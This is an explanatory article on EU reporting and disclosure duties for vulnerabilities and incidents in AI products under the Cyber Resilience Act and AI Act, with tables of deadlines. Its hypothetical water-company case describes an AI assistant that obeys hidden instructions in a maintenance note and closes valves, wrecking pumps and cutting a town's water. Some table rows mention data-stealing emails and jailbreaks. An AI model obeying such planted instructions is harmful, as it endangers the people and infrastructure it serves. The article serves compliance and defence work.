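OpenAI's plan for critical vulnerabilities is voluntary, like most vendor arrangements for reporting and publishing them, but the European Union has begun to add legal duties. Since 11 September 2026, a company that sells software or connected devices in the EU has had to tell the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in one of its products. Werry, Kerr-Shaw and colleagues (2026) describe this as a change from voluntary sharing to hard legal requirements in *Get Ready*, their guide for companies.

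The duty comes from the Cyber Resilience Act, which is the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024). A second law, the AI Act, requires companies to report serious harm involving certain AI systems and models. The dates have moved, most recently through amendments in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), published on 24 July:

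| Duty | Law | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Report serious incidents involving the most powerful general-purpose models | AI Act | 2 August 2025 |
| Report exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents | Cyber Resilience Act | 11 September 2026 |
| Report serious incidents involving AI in listed high-risk uses, such as critical infrastructure | AI Act | 2 December 2027, in practice |
| Keep an SBOM, fix vulnerabilities and publish information about them | Cyber Resilience Act | 11 December 2027 |
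| Report serious incidents involving high-risk AI in regulated products, such as lifts | AI Act | 2 August 2028, in practice |

The AI Act's reporting duty for high-risk systems was due to start on 2 August 2026, and older guides still give that date. The July amendments postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, so the duty does not yet apply to any system.

### Reporting an attack within 24 hours

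Under the Cyber Resilience Act, a manufacturer must report a vulnerability if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited it without the system owner's permission. It must also report severe incidents, mainly attacks on its own development, production or maintenance. The act's example is an attacker who inserts malicious code into the security update channel. An attacker who poisoned the training data of a model built into a product could probably cause a severe incident too.

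| Report | Exploited vulnerability | Severe incident |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Within 24 hours of learning of it | Within 24 hours of learning of it |
| Fuller notification | Within 72 hours of learning of it | Within 72 hours of learning of it |
| Final report | Within 14 days of a fix or mitigation becoming available | Within one month of the fuller notification |

The manufacturer files each report once, through a website run by ENISA. The report goes to the national incident response team of the country where the manufacturer makes most of its decisions about product security, and ENISA normally sees it at the same time. That team forwards it to its counterparts wherever the product is on sale. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act*, a team can delay forwarding a report on security grounds, and the Commission adopted detailed rules for such delays in December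 2025.

The reporting deadlines start when the manufacturer learns of the attack, however it finds out. Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* gives a customer complaint and a media report as examples. The duty to report covers products that were already on sale, including those the manufacturer no longer supports, but the manufacturer does not have to search its old products for past attacks.

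The manufacturer must also warn affected users and tell them how to protect themselves, "where appropriate in a structured, machine-readable format". If the manufacturer is too slow, the response team can warn users instead.

Breaking these rules can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, but the article on fines does not apply until 11 December 2027. Small companies will not face fines for missing the 24-hour deadline.

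### Publishing information about fixed vulnerabilities

From December 2027, manufacturers must publish information about each vulnerability once a security update is available. They can delay publication in justified cases until users have had a chance to install the update. The required contents correspond closely to the fields of a CSAF advisory:

| What the manufacturer must publish | Where it fits in CSAF |
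|---|---|
| A description of the vulnerability | `notes` |
| Information that lets users identify the product | `product_tree` |
| The impact | `threats` |
| The severity | `scores` |
| How to remedy it | `remediations` |

The act does not name CSAF, and a web page would satisfy the publication duty. Germany's BSI includes CSAF in its technical guideline TR-03183 as a way to distribute vulnerability information. A manufacturer that already publishes CSAF files could use them for both these notices and the machine-readable warnings about attacks.

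Manufacturers must also draw up an SBOM in a common machine-readable format, but it only needs to cover "top-level dependencies", the components the product uses directly. An AI assistant's SBOM could therefore list an agent framework but omit a vulnerable library inside it. Manufacturers don't have to publish the SBOM or give it to customers, although authorities can ask for it. The Commission can specify the format and contents.

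It is unclear whether a model's weights belong in the SBOM. The act defines software as the part of a system that "consists of computer code", and weights are only numbers. A cautious manufacturer would list the model anyway.

### How far the law reaches hosted AI

A remote service counts as part of a product if the manufacturer designed the service, or was responsible for its design, and the product cannot perform one of its functions without it. The act gives the example of a phone app that depends on its maker's own online service. Addleshaw Goddard's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* reports that the Commission's final guidance excludes software that runs remotely and that customers only access. The guidance, published on 27 July 2026, is not binding, but authorities are expected to follow it, according to Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026).

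The same AI assistant could therefore be covered when people use it through the vendor's phone app but not through a browser. If an attacker exploited the service behind both, the vendor would probably have to report the attack because of the app.

This could affect the dispute over whether hosted services need advisories. OpenAI generally doesn't assign CVE IDs to vulnerabilities on its servers. From December 2027, it might have to publish information about some of them if the servers count as part of its apps, though the act does not require a CVE ID. The duty to publish applies once a vendor makes a "security update" available, and it is also unclear whether repairing its own servers counts as doing so.

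Cloud services outside the Cyber Resilience Act can fall under NIS 2, an EU directive on the security of important organisations and services.

### What the AI Act adds

The AI Act's duty to report serious incidents depends on harm, whether or not there was an attack. An incident is serious if an AI system directly or indirectly leads to a person's death or serious harm to their health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

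The provider of a high-risk system, usually the company that sells it under its own name, must report serious incidents to the national authority that enforces product rules (the market surveillance authority), as Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents* explains. The usual deadline is 15 days, but it is 10 if someone has died and two if critical infrastructure is seriously disrupted. A provider that also developed the system's general-purpose model will in many cases report to the Commission's AI Office instead.

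Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning those powerful enough to cause harm on a large scale, must report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice sets deadlines for these reports, which are also listed in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. They include five days for a serious cybersecurity breach such as the theft of model weights. The Commission has published a template for the reports, according to MLex's *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models*.

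### An attack on a water company

Suppose Example Controls, a company in Dublin, starts selling a pump controller called PumpMate in January 2028. Its built-in assistant reads maintenance notes and can open and close valves. The assistant uses Lumen, a general-purpose model with systemic risk, which runs on the servers of an American company, Example Minds.

An attacker sends a French water company a maintenance note containing hidden instructions. PumpMate's assistant follows them and closes the valves while the pumps are running, which wrecks the pumps and cuts off a town's water. At 09:00 on Monday 7 February, Example Controls receives logs that show what happened.

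The Cyber Resilience Act applies because an attacker has exploited a weakness in PumpMate. The assistant is also likely to be high-risk. Under the July amendments, an AI system used only for convenience does not count as a safety component, but one whose failure would endanger health and safety does. Assuming that the damage qualifies as serious and irreversible, the reports would be:

| Deadline | Who reports what | To whom | Law |
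|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 8 February, 09:00 | Example Controls sends an early warning | Irish response team and ENISA | Cyber Resilience Act |
| Wednesday 9 February | Example Controls reports a serious incident | French market surveillance authority | AI Act |
| Thursday 10 February, 09:00 | Example Controls describes the attack and any protective measures | Irish response team and ENISA | Cyber Resilience Act |
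| Two days after Example Minds learns of the incident, if it follows the code | Example Minds reports Lumen's part in it | AI Office | AI Act |
| 14 days after a fix or mitigation is available | Example Controls sends a final report | Irish response team and ENISA | Cyber Resilience Act |

Example Controls must also warn the affected water companies, but the act sets no deadline in hours for that warning. A CSAF advisory could list PumpMate as `known_affected` and recommend disconnecting the assistant from the valves as a `workaround`.

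That workaround may start the 14-day period for the final report, because the act covers mitigating measures as well as corrective ones. The Commission's web page mentions only a "corrective measure". The difference matters for prompt injection, which may never have a complete fix. If Example Controls recommends the workaround on 8 February, it should plan to send the final report by 22 February.

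If the same attack happened today, Example Controls would have to file only the reports required by the Cyber Resilience Act, while Example Minds would already have its duty to the AI Office. If the product were an ordinary smart speaker and the attacker only used it to steal the owner's messages, the AI Act's high-risk rules would probably never apply.

### What the model's supplier owes the device maker

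Example Minds owes Example Controls information mainly under the AI Act. Since August 2025, providers of general-purpose models have had to give documentation of their models' capabilities and limits to companies that build on those models. From December 2027, the two companies must also have a written agreement on the information, technical access and help that Example Controls needs to comply with the high-risk rules. The July amendments added fines for ignoring this requirement. Suppliers of free, open-source tools are exempt, but suppliers of general-purpose models are not, even if anyone can download the model.

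The Cyber Resilience Act adds little here. Example Minds designed Lumen for all its customers and runs it independently, so Lumen is probably not part of PumpMate under the act. If Example Minds instead sold Lumen as software to install on the controller, it would also be a manufacturer, with its own 24-hour deadline and a duty to warn affected users, presumably including Example Controls.

From December 2027, a manufacturer that finds a vulnerability in a component must also tell whoever makes or maintains the component and share any fix it has developed. This could help volunteers who maintain agent tools, since they would get proposed fixes as well as vulnerability reports.

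Neither law gives Example Minds a deadline for telling Example Controls about a new way to manipulate Lumen. Example Controls should set one in the written agreement, which should also require notice of model changes and access to logs. Without the logs, Example Controls may struggle to work out what happened in time to file its reports.

### Attacks and flaws that neither law covers

Many of the AI flaws that researchers find would not require a report under either law:

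| Event | Cyber Resilience Act | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers show that an email can steal data through Copilot, but no attacker does it | No report, because good-faith testing is not exploitation | No report, because nobody suffered harm |
| A user jailbreaks a chatbot and it writes a phishing email, which nobody sends | No report, because nobody has breached a product's security | No report, because nobody suffered harm |
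| An attacker steals messages through an assistant that people use only in a browser | Probably no report, because the assistant is not a covered product | Usually no report, unless the system is high-risk or its model has systemic risk |

In the last case, data protection law may still require a report if the messages contain personal data. The jailbreaks that CERT/CC disclosed in 2025 would also fall outside both laws. A regulator that relies on mandatory reports would learn about such flaws only after someone had used them to cause serious harm.

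One kind of jailbreak now has legal consequences even where no reporting duty applies. Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has banned AI systems that foreseeably produce sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material, unless the provider has adequate safeguards. Providers must also correct misuse that they observe or that others report, including methods of bypassing the safeguards. A provider that ignored a report of such a jailbreak could therefore be breaking the law, although it could legally ignore a report of one that produces phishing emails.

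Anyone can voluntarily report a product vulnerability or a near miss to a national response team or ENISA, and reporting does not by itself increase their legal liability. But the teams are allowed to handle mandatory reports first.

### Double reporting and the first three months

Example Controls would have to describe the same attack to authorities in two countries within three days. A high-risk product that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's security requirements can also count as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements, but no equivalent rule lets one incident report satisfy both laws.

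In *AI Act* (2025), a consultation on draft guidance for high-risk systems, the European Commission asked for examples of how the new duty interacts with other reporting rules. Banks and other financial companies already report major technology incidents under a separate law. Under the draft, they would send an additional AI Act report only if an incident affected fundamental rights, according to A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents*. A similar exemption would help device makers, provided the response team passed the report to the AI authority.

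Poorly designed forms can add to the work. AI Act reports can be initial, intermediate or final, and act legal would have expected the template to have a clear field for stating which one a company is sending.

*A Newly Adopted Delegated Act Lets Authorities Hit Pause on Vulnerability Disclosure* (2026), from the unofficial guide to the law at cyberresilienceact.eu, warns that the reporting website could attract attackers, like any store of unfixed vulnerabilities. The 72-hour notification has to describe only the general nature of the attack, which limits what a thief could learn, but a skilled attacker would know where to look from just the product's name and the type of weakness.

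The reporting website was ready only just in time for the reporting duties, which began on 11 September according to NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). On 19 August, SIQ's *Reminder* (2026) said that the site's final address was still unpublished, though instructions were available. ENISA's *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)* shows that the agency revised some of its instructions on 10 September and had to update the documentation again after upgrading the site on 4 November.

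ENISA's page gives no number of reports received, so it is too early to judge whether companies are complying or whether the warnings help anyone. By September 2028, ENISA must deliver its first report on trends and the Commission must assess how well the website works. To be useful for AI products, these reviews would need to count attacks on AI separately and show how often a warning reached other companies that use the same model.
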